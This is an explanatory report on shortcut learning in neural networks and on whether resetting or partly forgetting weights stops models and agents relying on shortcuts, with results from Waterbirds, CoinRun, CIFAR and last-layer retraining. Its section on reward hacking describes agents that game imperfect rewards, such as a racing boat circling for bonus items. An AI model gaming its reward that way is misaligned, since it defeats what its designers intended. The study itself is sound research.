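# Resets and deliberate forgetting as a way to stop AI agents relying on brittle shortcuts

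## What a shortcut is and what a reset erases

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue or strategy that works in training but fails once its link to the real task breaks. Suppose a program is trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them, so it can get nearly all of them right by recognising the water. It may well then label a duck on a lawn a landbird. The usual remedies change the training data or the training objective. A less obvious remedy is to make the system forget by returning part of it to an earlier or random state (a reset), then train it again and check whether the shortcut returns.

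In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, a standard test case for the bird problem. They placed birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another so they could control how often the two matched. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. Getting all 56 wrong lowers a network's training accuracy by just over 1 percentage point.

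An agent, a system that chooses one action after another, can pick up a shortcut in much the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed it less often than the researchers estimated a player would miss an invisible coin. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly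 placed coins.

### Shortcuts, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that solves the training examples and new examples of the same kind, but fails when the examples change in some systematic way. The intended solution keeps working after such a change. In the paper's toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners, so nothing in the data indicated that the network should use shape rather than position. The network learned the positions, scored well on new images with the same layout, and did no better than guessing when the shapes moved.

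*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation from a shortcut. If waterbirds and water go together in the data, that correlation is spurious when the task is to judge the bird, but it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. A reset changes the model and leaves the correlation in the data.

Reward hacking is a fault of a different origin. An agent usually learns from a reward, a number that scores what it does, and designers often cannot write down a reward that captures everything they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true one. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows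 the track. Their formal condition compares policies, a policy being the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the stand-in, and J₂(π) for the same under the true reward. The pair of rewards is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a change for the better on paper is a change for the worse in fact. Suppose a household robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, and by the true count it loses by 1 to 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for saying that hacking has actually happened: the trained policy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a driving task.

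The reward in the coin game was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different goal. They distinguish it from the boat's failure by how each agent scores on the reward its designers wrote. The boat scores highly, whereas the coin agent scores badly once the coin has moved. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise reserve the term for failures that occur despite correct feedback in training. Usage has not settled, however, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or closely related terms for reward hacking.

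This distinction matters for resets because a boat that forgets everything and trains again under the same reward will still be rewarded for circling. The coin agent's reward, by contrast, would favour the right behaviour if its training levels ever let it learn the difference between that behaviour and the shortcut.

### What a reset can erase, and what can survive

A neural network turns its input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to respond to simple patterns, and the last layer turns the features it receives into an answer. Training starts from random weights (the random initialisation) and adjusts them bit by bit to reduce error or, in an agent, to earn more reward. The algorithm that adjusts the weights, the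 optimiser, often keeps its own record, such as running averages of the directions in which recent examples have pushed each weight. Many agents also have a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they keep training on.

Language models add a few more places where information can persist. The model is a policy whose action is the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning commonly ties it to a reference policy, a fixed copy of the model. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, training maximises the average reward minus β·D_KL(π‖π_ref), where the second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the copy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A language-model agent may also hold text outside the weights, both in stored notes that return in later tasks and in the working context, which is the text the model can read during the current task.

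A shortcut can sit in several of these places at once, so what a reset leaves alone is as important as what it removes.

| What the reset erases | What can survive it |
|---|---|
| All weights | Training data, a replay buffer, stored notes, outputs of the old network from which a new one can learn |
| Some layers | The features in the remaining layers |
| Optimiser state | Every weight |
| Reference policy (another copy takes its place) | The model's current weights; only the target of the penalty changes |
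| Stored notes | The weights, with any habit from training |
| Working context | The weights and the stored notes |

*Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) counts a step as forgetting only if it lowers accuracy on the training data while preserving some information about those data. In practice, the network should do worse than before but still better than chance. Giving a network entirely new random weights fails this test because the network retains nothing from its training. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes buffers as well as weights in a learner's state. Under that definition, an agent that loses all its weights but keeps its replay buffer has lost only part of its state.

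This kind of partial loss can be called "constrained amnesia", though this is not an established term. The designer limits what is forgotten so that particular weights, data or notes survive. Zhou and colleagues use the term "forget-and-relearn", and they distinguish resetting weights to new random values from rewinding them to their values at the start of training. This report counts both as resets.

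In reinforcement learning, "reset" can also mean returning the environment to a starting state, which erases nothing the agent has learned. In CoinRun, for example, the episode ends when the character reaches the coin, and a new one begins with the character back at the left. Shah and colleagues describe a "reset-free" setting in which an agent chops trees in a small world that never restarts. If it chops too many, they grow back only slowly. Resetting the agent's network in any of the ways listed in the table above would not restore the trees.

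### The claim in three steps

The case for resets as a cure for shortcuts is a chain, and it holds only if each link does:

1. The reset erases the shortcut more than it erases the useful knowledge.
2. Relearning does not bring the shortcut back.
3. The gain exceeds the cost in computation, in performance and in any skill that does not return.

The argument for selective erasure comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues. They propose that repeated forgetting and retraining strengthens features that are useful under many different conditions, provided the forgetting affects undesirable features most. In their work on images, the undesirable features are those that belong to memorised examples, and they use difficult or mislabelled images as a stand-in for these. But shortcuts are often easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues liken them to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, the tendency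 of speakers to say things in the way that takes the least effort. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives one explanation for shortcuts as the cue being easier to learn than the real features, though models sometimes prefer the cue even when it isn't easier. A reset that spares whatever was easy to learn could therefore leave a model relying on water to recognise ducks, and erase what it had learned from the few ducks on land.

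Whether the shortcut returns depends largely on what the system relearns from. As Shah and colleagues point out, when two sets of weights do equally well in training, the choice between them depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, including the random initialisation. Starting again from new random weights changes only the part due to chance. If every coin is still at the far right, "go right" is as good a solution as it was before, and presumably as easy to find. If some of the coins move, the new data may be enough to remove the shortcut without any forgetting, as the result with 2% of levels suggests. A fair test therefore needs a second system that trains on the same new data for just as long but is never reset. Without that comparison, nobody can tell what the forgetting contributed or whether it was worth doing.

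### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

For a classifier, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy. The tester groups the test images by correct answer and cue, calculates the accuracy within each group and reports the lowest. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each kind of bird on each kind of background. The lowest-scoring group is usually one in which the background points to the wrong answer. Since such images are rare in training, the test set needs more of them. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) notes that the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, have equal numbers of images on the two backgrounds within each class.

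The training score cannot show whether a network relies on a shortcut. In the original Waterbirds experiments, Sagawa and colleagues gave a network ordinary training until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain that a large enough network can rely on the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. They checked this on artificial data in which they controlled the cue. Making the model larger raised its error on the worst group, but this harm disappeared when they replaced the misleading cue with noise.

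Average test accuracy is hardly more informative. The 2019 experiments also included two networks with a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped them from fitting the training images perfectly. One was trained with an otherwise ordinary objective and reached 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% in the worst group. The other was trained with an objective that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst, and it reached 96.6% and 84.6%. Across the three networks, average accuracy differs by less than two points, while worst-group accuracy differs by more than sixty.

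Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. Someone must already know the shortcut to draw up the groups. Real groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the cue, for instance if one has more wrong labels. And a good score need not carry over to a slightly different test. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the performance of one existing method, PDE, dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed, which on Waterbirds meant a different mix of species.

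An improvement after a reset can mean a higher training score, better performance under new conditions, or less use of a known shortcut, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, a bird classifier can become more accurate in every group of images while relying on the background as much as before. Some networks also lose plasticity (the ability to keep learning from new data) because of damage done early in training. A reset may help them by restoring plasticity, even when no shortcut is involved.

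The more direct test is to make the cue and the task call for different responses and record which one the system follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard image networks label "elephant". Moving the coin applies the same test to an agent. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where the red line stood in its way, so it was following colour more than shape.

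Testing agents this way requires some precautions. One is the invisible-coin baseline, because an agent may reach the right object by luck. Another is to count agents that die or get stuck separately, since those failures are not evidence of a shortcut. Even then, the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy had thus learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. A reset that wiped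 only the policy would leave the critic's shortcut in place, where it would influence what the policy relearns.

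## Reinitialising the later layers of image classifiers

A reset can remove a shortcut only if it affects the part of the system that holds the shortcut. In an image classifier, the obvious choice is which layers to reset. Zhou and colleagues reset the later layers, keep the earlier ones, and retrain the whole network on the same images. They base the method on a more general idea about forgetting, which they also apply to agents that invent a shared language.

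### The forget-and-relearn hypothesis

The requirement that forgetting should lower accuracy but preserve some information has an exact form. Call the trained network N, its training images D, and its accuracy on those images Acc(N). Let C be the average accuracy of networks with random, untrained weights. An operation f, which may involve chance, counts as forgetting if it meets two conditions:

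1. Whenever Acc(N) > C, the operation always lowers accuracy, so that Acc(f(N)) < Acc(N).
2. The mutual information I(f(N); D) is greater than zero.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The network can build on the surviving information to regain the lost accuracy.

In the forget-and-relearn hypothesis, resets create the varied conditions that strengthen useful features, because each reset gives the network a different starting point for retraining.

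This only works if resets are selective. To check this, the researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and damaged a copy of it at every training step. They either gave a random subset of the weights new random values, or set the smallest weights to zero and returned the rest to earlier values. They then compared the copy's accuracy on easy and difficult training images. The difficult ones were the 10% with the smallest output margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores. In another version, they gave 10% of the images random labels and compared these with the correctly labelled ones. Both kinds of damage lowered accuracy more on the difficult and mislabelled images, even when the undamaged network got every image in both groups right.

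The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The researchers took a pretrained network and used only images that it classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% on both the easy and the difficult images. After they gave 20% of the weights new random values, accuracy fell to 45.6% on the easy images and 17.9% on the difficult ones. Setting the smallest half of the weights to zero instead reduced accuracy less, to 89.8% and 47.3% respectively. Resets therefore harm accuracy more on difficult images, but a large enough reset also greatly reduces it on easy ones.

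### Later-layer forgetting

Random damage of this kind affects all layers alike. Zhou and colleagues looked for a more precise target in earlier research on prediction depth, the layer after which a network's answer for an image stops changing. Researchers determine the answer at each layer from the labels of the training images with the most similar internal features at that layer. Difficult images tend to have a greater prediction depth, which suggests that the later layers hold much of what the network has memorised about them.

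Later-layer forgetting uses this in a simple loop:

1. Train the network for 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. This is one generation.
2. Choose a layer threshold L. Keep the weights of every layer before L, and give all weights from L onwards new random values.
3. Train the whole network for another 200 epochs on the same images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same threshold.

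The researchers chose the threshold L by trying at most six values. For ResNet18, a standard image network, the best value on the Flower dataset meant resetting 75% of the weights.

They compared the method with knowledge evolution, introduced by Ahmed Taha and colleagues in 2021, and with a network trained for the same number of epochs without any reset. Knowledge evolution divides the weights of every layer into two sets before training begins. The "fit-hypothesis" carries over from one generation to the next, while the "reset-hypothesis" gets new random values each time. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on test images after ten extra generations. All versions used label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming completely confident in its answers.

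| Dataset | One generation | Equally long ordinary training | Knowledge evolution | Later-layer forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 51.02% | 66.89% | 63.25% | 70.87% |
| CUB (birds) | 58.92% | 70.50% | 66.51% | 72.47% |
| Aircraft | 57.16% | 65.29% | 63.32% | 70.82% |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | 56.04% | 61.29% | 59.58% | 64.40% |
| Stanford Dogs | 63.64% | 66.19% | 63.86% | 68.51% |

On Flower, the last column is almost 20 points higher than the first. Training longer added nearly 16 of those points and forgetting added about 4, so comparing only these two columns would overstate the effect of forgetting.

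Knowledge evolution did worse than equally long ordinary training on all five datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how little it made the network forget: after the first generation or two, accuracy on the training images stayed close to 100% even immediately after a reset. But when they replaced label smoothing with CS-KD, another technique against overfitting, knowledge evolution beat equally long ordinary training on Aircraft, MIT67 and Stanford Dogs. Later-layer forgetting still beat both methods on all five datasets.

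### Where the advantage disappears

All five datasets have few training images per class; Flower, for example, has 1,020 images for 102 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 500 images for each of 200 classes, later-layer forgetting reached 56.92% accuracy after ten extra generations. Ordinary training of the same length reached 49.27%, which is worse than the 54.37% after a single generation. The single generation is therefore the fairer baseline, and the gain over it is about 2.5 points.

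On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, the researchers used stronger networks and found no significant gain. For instance, WideResNet reached 95.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with forgetting and 96.32% with ordinary training of the same length. On CIFAR-100, it reached 80.95% with forgetting and 81.29% with ordinary training.

Other work on resets found similar limits. *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers, 2021) proposed a layer-wise method that resets the network in rounds. The first round keeps only the lowest block of layers and resets everything above it. Each later round keeps one more block, and the whole network trains again after each reset. The method also rescales the kept weights and adds a step that standardises the output of the last kept block. In more than 2,000 experiments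 on 12 datasets and four kinds of network, it often did better than four other ways of resetting, including knowledge evolution. The gains were mainly on small datasets, and resets did not seem to help on large ones.

Zhou and colleagues ran the layer-wise method on their own five datasets. Later-layer forgetting beat it by 1 to 2 points on each dataset with label smoothing, but the layer-wise method was slightly ahead on Flower with CS-KD. The layer-wise method worked best for them without rescaling and standardisation, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found important. The details of these methods evidently do not transfer well from one set-up to another.

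Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained over 15,000 networks to see whether resets add anything to the techniques that practitioners already use. Every method had the same number of training steps. Besides the layer-wise method, they tested Shrink & Perturb, which alters all weights at once by the rule

θ_new = λθ + γθ_init,

where θ stands for the current weights and θ_init for fresh random ones. With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the network keeps a shrunken version of what it had and gains a little noise. On CIFAR-10, without any other protection against overfitting, ordinary training reached 83.8%, the layer-wise method 87.6% and Shrink & Perturb 88.8%. The researchers then added randomly altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights and a schedule that gradually reduces the size of the training steps. With all three carefully tuned, ordinary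 training reached 95.0% and both reset methods 94.7%. So on clean data, resets mostly did a job that better training could do without them.

Resets did help alongside all the other techniques when the researchers gave some of the training images random labels. On Tiny-ImageNet with 40% random labels, Shrink & Perturb improved accuracy by more than 15 points when the network also learned to imitate its own predictions from before the reset. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that resets help here because networks learn mislabelled images later, and in deeper layers, so repeated resets interrupt the memorising before it is complete.

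### Why the early layers improve

If resetting the later layers helps because it removes undesirable information, resetting the early layers should do harm. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Flower by resetting 6% of the weights in one version and 25% in another. Both versions did worse than equally long ordinary training, and worse than resetting the later layers, even though that erases far more weights.

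There are still two ways in which resetting the later layers could help. The later layers might learn better the second time because they can now build on well-developed early features. Or the early layers might be the ones that improve, because they have to support a new set of later layers in every generation. Zhou and colleagues separated the two explanations by freezing parts of the network so that training could not change them:

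- They froze the early layers after the first generation and kept resetting and retraining the later ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly.
- They gave the later layers new random weights in each generation and froze them there, except for the output layer. The early layers continued to train, and accuracy still improved considerably.
- They repeated the second experiment but used the same random weights for the frozen layers every time. The result was much worse.

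The benefit therefore came from early layers that had to work with many different later layers. This fits the hypothesis that relearning favours features useful under varied conditions. The early layers also did more of the classification. After later-layer forgetting, a classifier using only the features from layer 6 was almost perfect on the training images, whereas ordinary training needed more layers to reach that accuracy.

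These experiments vary only the network's weights. The images and labels stay the same in every generation, so a shortcut can survive as easily as a feature of the real task.

### Why forgetting could preserve a shortcut

Resets seem well suited to removing a network's reliance on coincidental patterns. In an artificial task designed by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, each example consists of 128 numbers, of which the first three determine the correct answer and the other 125 are random noise. Ordinary training fit all 256 training examples but reached only 50.7% accuracy on new ones, while the layer-wise method reached 72.3%. The noise matches the answers only by coincidence, and different starting weights presumably lead the network to different coincidences. Resets seem less suited to removing reliance on the background in Waterbirds, because it matches the bird in nearly all the training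 images, whatever weights the network starts from.

Selective forgetting may even increase reliance on a shortcut. For a network that relies on the background, a waterbird on land is much like a mislabelled landbird, an exception that it has to learn individually. Resets that mainly erase exceptions could therefore remove what the network learned from these counterexamples and keep the shortcut. This argument combines separate findings. Zhou and colleagues did not test it because they never measured reliance on a known shortcut, but several other results are relevant.

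The closest evidence comes from *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which examines networks trained on data with a misleading cue, such as Waterbirds. The researchers found a small set of "critical neurons" that strongly affect accuracy on the minority groups, the images in which cue and answer disagree. Disturbing these neurons substantially lowered accuracy there and hardly affected the majority. This supports the idea that a network can lose its counterexamples without losing the shortcut. However, the researchers selected those neurons by the size of their weights and gradients, and resetting entire layers is much less precise.

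*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) argues that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real features, and that networks learn such easy cues early in training and in their first layers. In one experiment, the researchers stacked two pictures. The lower one showed the real object, a coat or a dress, and the upper one always matched the correct answer. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to classify than clothing, the network scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind, but only 50.75%, no better than guessing, once the upper picture was blanked out. When the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, the network scored 98.95% without it. If easy cues do live in the first layers, resetting the later layers keeps the features that a shortcut depends on. The reset does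 erase the weights that turn those features into an answer, but retraining on the same images is likely to restore them.

Theory points the same way, at least for very simple networks. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a network with two layers. Let R_s be the noisiness of the misleading cue relative to its strength, and R_c the same ratio for the real feature. At a certain point early in training, the real feature contributes at most about

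√2 · R_s / R_c

to the network's output, apart from small error terms. If the cue is much cleaner than the real feature, this is close to zero, even when the real feature predicts the answer better. The proof assumes a network that trains from scratch, so it does not strictly cover one that keeps its early layers. Those layers, however, may already contain the cue.

Sagawa and colleagues' theory of why large networks memorise exceptions raises a further problem. In their model, the real feature is noisier than the cue, so the more a classifier uses the real feature, the more of the ordinary, majority examples it has to memorise. If it relies on the cue instead, it has to memorise only the minority. Any procedure that discourages memorisation in general could therefore push a network towards the shortcut.

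Some evidence counts against the argument. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks trained on artificial tasks form two groups of neurons, one for the misleading cue and one for the real feature. In a four-layer network, both groups extended through the layers side by side. Resetting whole layers would then damage both groups, so a designer who wanted to remove the cue would have to select neurons rather than layers. The cue neurons also kept their larger weights on the cue throughout training, so continued training did not remove them.

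The relearning stage could also help. Zhou and colleagues want the network to relearn the difficult images it forgets, noting that memorising rare examples often matters for accuracy on new ones. In their account, the network relearns these images through the simpler and more general features of its early layers. If it relearned the waterbirds on land by the shape of the bird, it could rely less on the background. If it memorised them again, or if the early layers encoded little besides water, the reset would not reduce that reliance. An experiment on Waterbirds could distinguish these outcomes by measuring accuracy in each of the four groups before a reset, immediately after it and after relearning, and comparing the results with those from an equally long run of ordinary training.

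### Random forgetting in adversarial training

A different test of brittleness uses images that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by solving

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

For each training image x_i, the inner step searches for the small change δ that most increases the error L, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. The limit ε keeps the changes almost invisible. Unlike moving a duck to a lawn, the attack does not isolate one known cue. After a certain point in this kind of training, networks keep improving on attacked training images but get worse on attacked test images, a problem that resembles memorisation.

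Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, tried to prevent this decline with small, frequent resets. They trained a version of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. From epoch 105 onwards, they reset a random 3.5% of the weights in the last two blocks to new random values every five epochs. They also added two components that don't involve forgetting. One is a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights taken just before each reset. The other is a penalty that keeps the first network's predictions close to the copy's. They used the averaged copy as the final network.

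The table shows accuracy on test images under a 20-step attack as each part was added. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 52.32% | 44.44% |
| With random forgetting | 52.32% | 48.86% |
| With forgetting and the averaged copy | 55.41% | 52.80% |
| With forgetting, the averaged copy and the penalty | 56.68% | 56.46% |

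Forgetting alone prevented more than half of the decline but left the best result unchanged. This result may have stayed the same because the best epoch came before the first reset. If so, stopping training at that epoch would have worked as well without forgetting.

The full method also did better than ordinary adversarial training against AutoAttack, a tougher combination of attacks, reaching 51.28% accuracy at the last epoch compared with 42.60%. It was more accurate across 19 kinds of natural image corruption too. Ramkumar and colleagues then tried resetting half the weights in a single block. Resetting an early block tended to lower accuracy on attacked test images, while resetting either of the last two reduced the overfitting.

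Most of the improvement came after the researchers added the averaged copy and the penalty, but another comparison suggests that forgetting mattered too. Under AutoAttack, a separate network that used weight averaging without forgetting reached 49.92% at its best but fell to 43.82% by the last epoch. With both forgetting and the averaged copy, the network reached 50.89% and finished at 49.30%. Averaging accounts for most of the higher peak, and forgetting seems to have kept the network near it.

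## Retraining the last layer on data without the shortcut

Later-layer forgetting retrains a network on the same images from which it learned the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which resets only the last layer and then trains it on a small set of different images in which the cue does not predict the answer.

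The method assumes that a network relying on a shortcut has usually learned the real features too, but gives them too little weight. To check this, the researchers trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
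|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, yet it told the birds apart about as well as the other networks on images without a misleading background.

### The method and its results

Deep feature reweighting has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full training set.
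2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, which is called the feature extractor.
3. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep all images from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others.
4. Train a new last layer on these images by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, pushes many of them to zero.

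The researchers repeated the last two steps ten times with different samples and averaged the weights. They used three datasets besides Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender; blond men make up 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and the cue is a word such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with group DRO, the worst-group objective from the original Waterbirds experiments.

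| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new last layer does about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But the new layer is trained on held-out images that group DRO uses only to choose its settings. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets.

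Resetting more of the network made the results worse. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when the researchers retrained only the last layer, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they retrained every layer from scratch. On CelebA, the figures were 88.3%, 83.0% and 77.8%. A small balanced set is presumably enough to reweight existing features but not to learn new ones.

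On Waterbirds, many of the features the new last layer uses come from ImageNet. Without earlier training on ImageNet, the new last layer reached only 53.9% accuracy in the worst group. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that a new last layer reached 88.2% on top of an extractor trained only on ImageNet. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, the figure was 94.0% before the extractor was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that networks learn the real feature when a shortcut is available.

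Experiments that start from random weights are better evidence. In one, Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the answer in 99.5% of training images. The network scored 0% in the worst group, and 80.4% with a new last layer. They also stacked pictures as Murali and colleagues did, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. When the harder picture was a coat or a dress, a new last layer could recognise it even if the digit had matched the answer in every training image. However, a network trained only on the digits did about as well (92.1%), so the original network may have learned general features that happened to suit clothing. When the harder picture was a car or a truck and the digit always matched, the network had learned few features that the new layer could use.

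The researchers also measured reliance on texture directly, with pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin. A standard ImageNet network chose the shape in 21.4% of cases. A new last layer, trained on images without their original texture, raised this to 34.0%, so most of the reliance on texture remained. Training the entire network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The new layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

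### A worked example

A small calculation separates the effect of the reset from the effect of the data. Suppose the extractor supplies just two features, the background and the bird's shape, each equal to +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The two kinds of bird are equally common. The background matches the label in 95% of training images and the shape in 90%, independently given the label. The best last layer weights each feature by its log-odds:

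ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the background,
ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 for the shape.

The last layer adds the two weighted features and outputs "waterbird" if the total is positive. When the features disagree, the background outweighs the shape, so the answer always follows the background. Accuracy is 100% on images where the background matches the bird, 0% where it doesn't, and 95% overall.

Resetting both weights to random values and training again on the same images brings them back to 2.94 and 2.20, because the error that logistic regression minimises has a single lowest point here. Training on balanced data instead brings the background's weight to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, because the background matches the label half the time.

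| Training of the last layer | Background weight | Shape weight | Accuracy where background matches | Accuracy where it misleads | Accuracy on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.94 | 2.20 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Reset, then original data | 2.94 | 2.20 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Reset, then balanced data | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Removing the shortcut lowers the score on the original mix by 5 points, because the background was a useful clue there. The averages in the earlier table dropped for a similar reason.

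Erasing weights does not by itself stop a model from relearning a shortcut that still lowers the training error. In this example, erasure is also unnecessary, because training the old weights on balanced data would give the same result. The same should be roughly true of deep feature reweighting, whose last step is also logistic regression. Its success is therefore evidence that changing the data helps, but is little evidence about whether forgetting does. The data don't have to be perfectly balanced. Once the background matches in fewer than 90% of the images, the shape has the larger weight, and accuracy is 90% in every group.

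Real last layers receive hundreds or thousands of features, often enough to fit every training image. When they can fit every image, the penalty on the weights affects which solution training reaches. *Complexity Matters* reports that retraining the last layer on the original training data, with a heavy L1 penalty, also made networks considerably more robust. Relearning from the same data can therefore help if the training procedure changes. In the example, the same weights came back because the procedure was also unchanged.

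### Why the cue stays after the network learns the real feature

*Complexity Matters* uses artificial data to show how the two features develop during training. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a fixed rule that determines the label from one part of the string. The other feature is a simpler rule applied to another part, and its result agrees with the label with probability λ. In one version, each rule is a parity, the product of all the values in its part. A parity gets much harder to learn as its part gets longer.

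The network learns the easier parity first. If it knows only that cue, the best weight for it is ln(λ / (1 − λ)), the same log-odds as in the worked example. This slows down what comes next. Many examples now have a low error already, so the push towards the core feature shrinks by a factor of

4λ(1 − λ),

which is 0.19 when λ is 0.95. With an unlimited supply of new examples, networks still learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but with limited data the delay led to worse performance.

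Whether the cue persisted after that depended on λ. It faded when λ was around 0.6, but at high values it stayed even with a penalty on the weights. To see why, suppose the network adds γ_c to its score for the correct answer because of the core feature, and adds or subtracts γ_s depending on whether the cue agrees. Up to a constant factor, its average error is

−λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s),

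where φ turns a score into a probability. For any finite γ_c, a positive γ_s gives a lower error than zero does, as long as λ is above one half. A network that has learned the real task thus still gains a little confidence from the cue.

Because the network uses separate groups of neurons for the cue and the core feature, a new last layer can help by lowering the weights on the cue neurons relative to those on the core neurons. This separation doesn't make it possible to identify the cue only by when the network learns it. In a second version of the data, with rules that a network can learn in stages, the network learned both features at the same time, and methods that identify the shortcut by what a network learns first failed.

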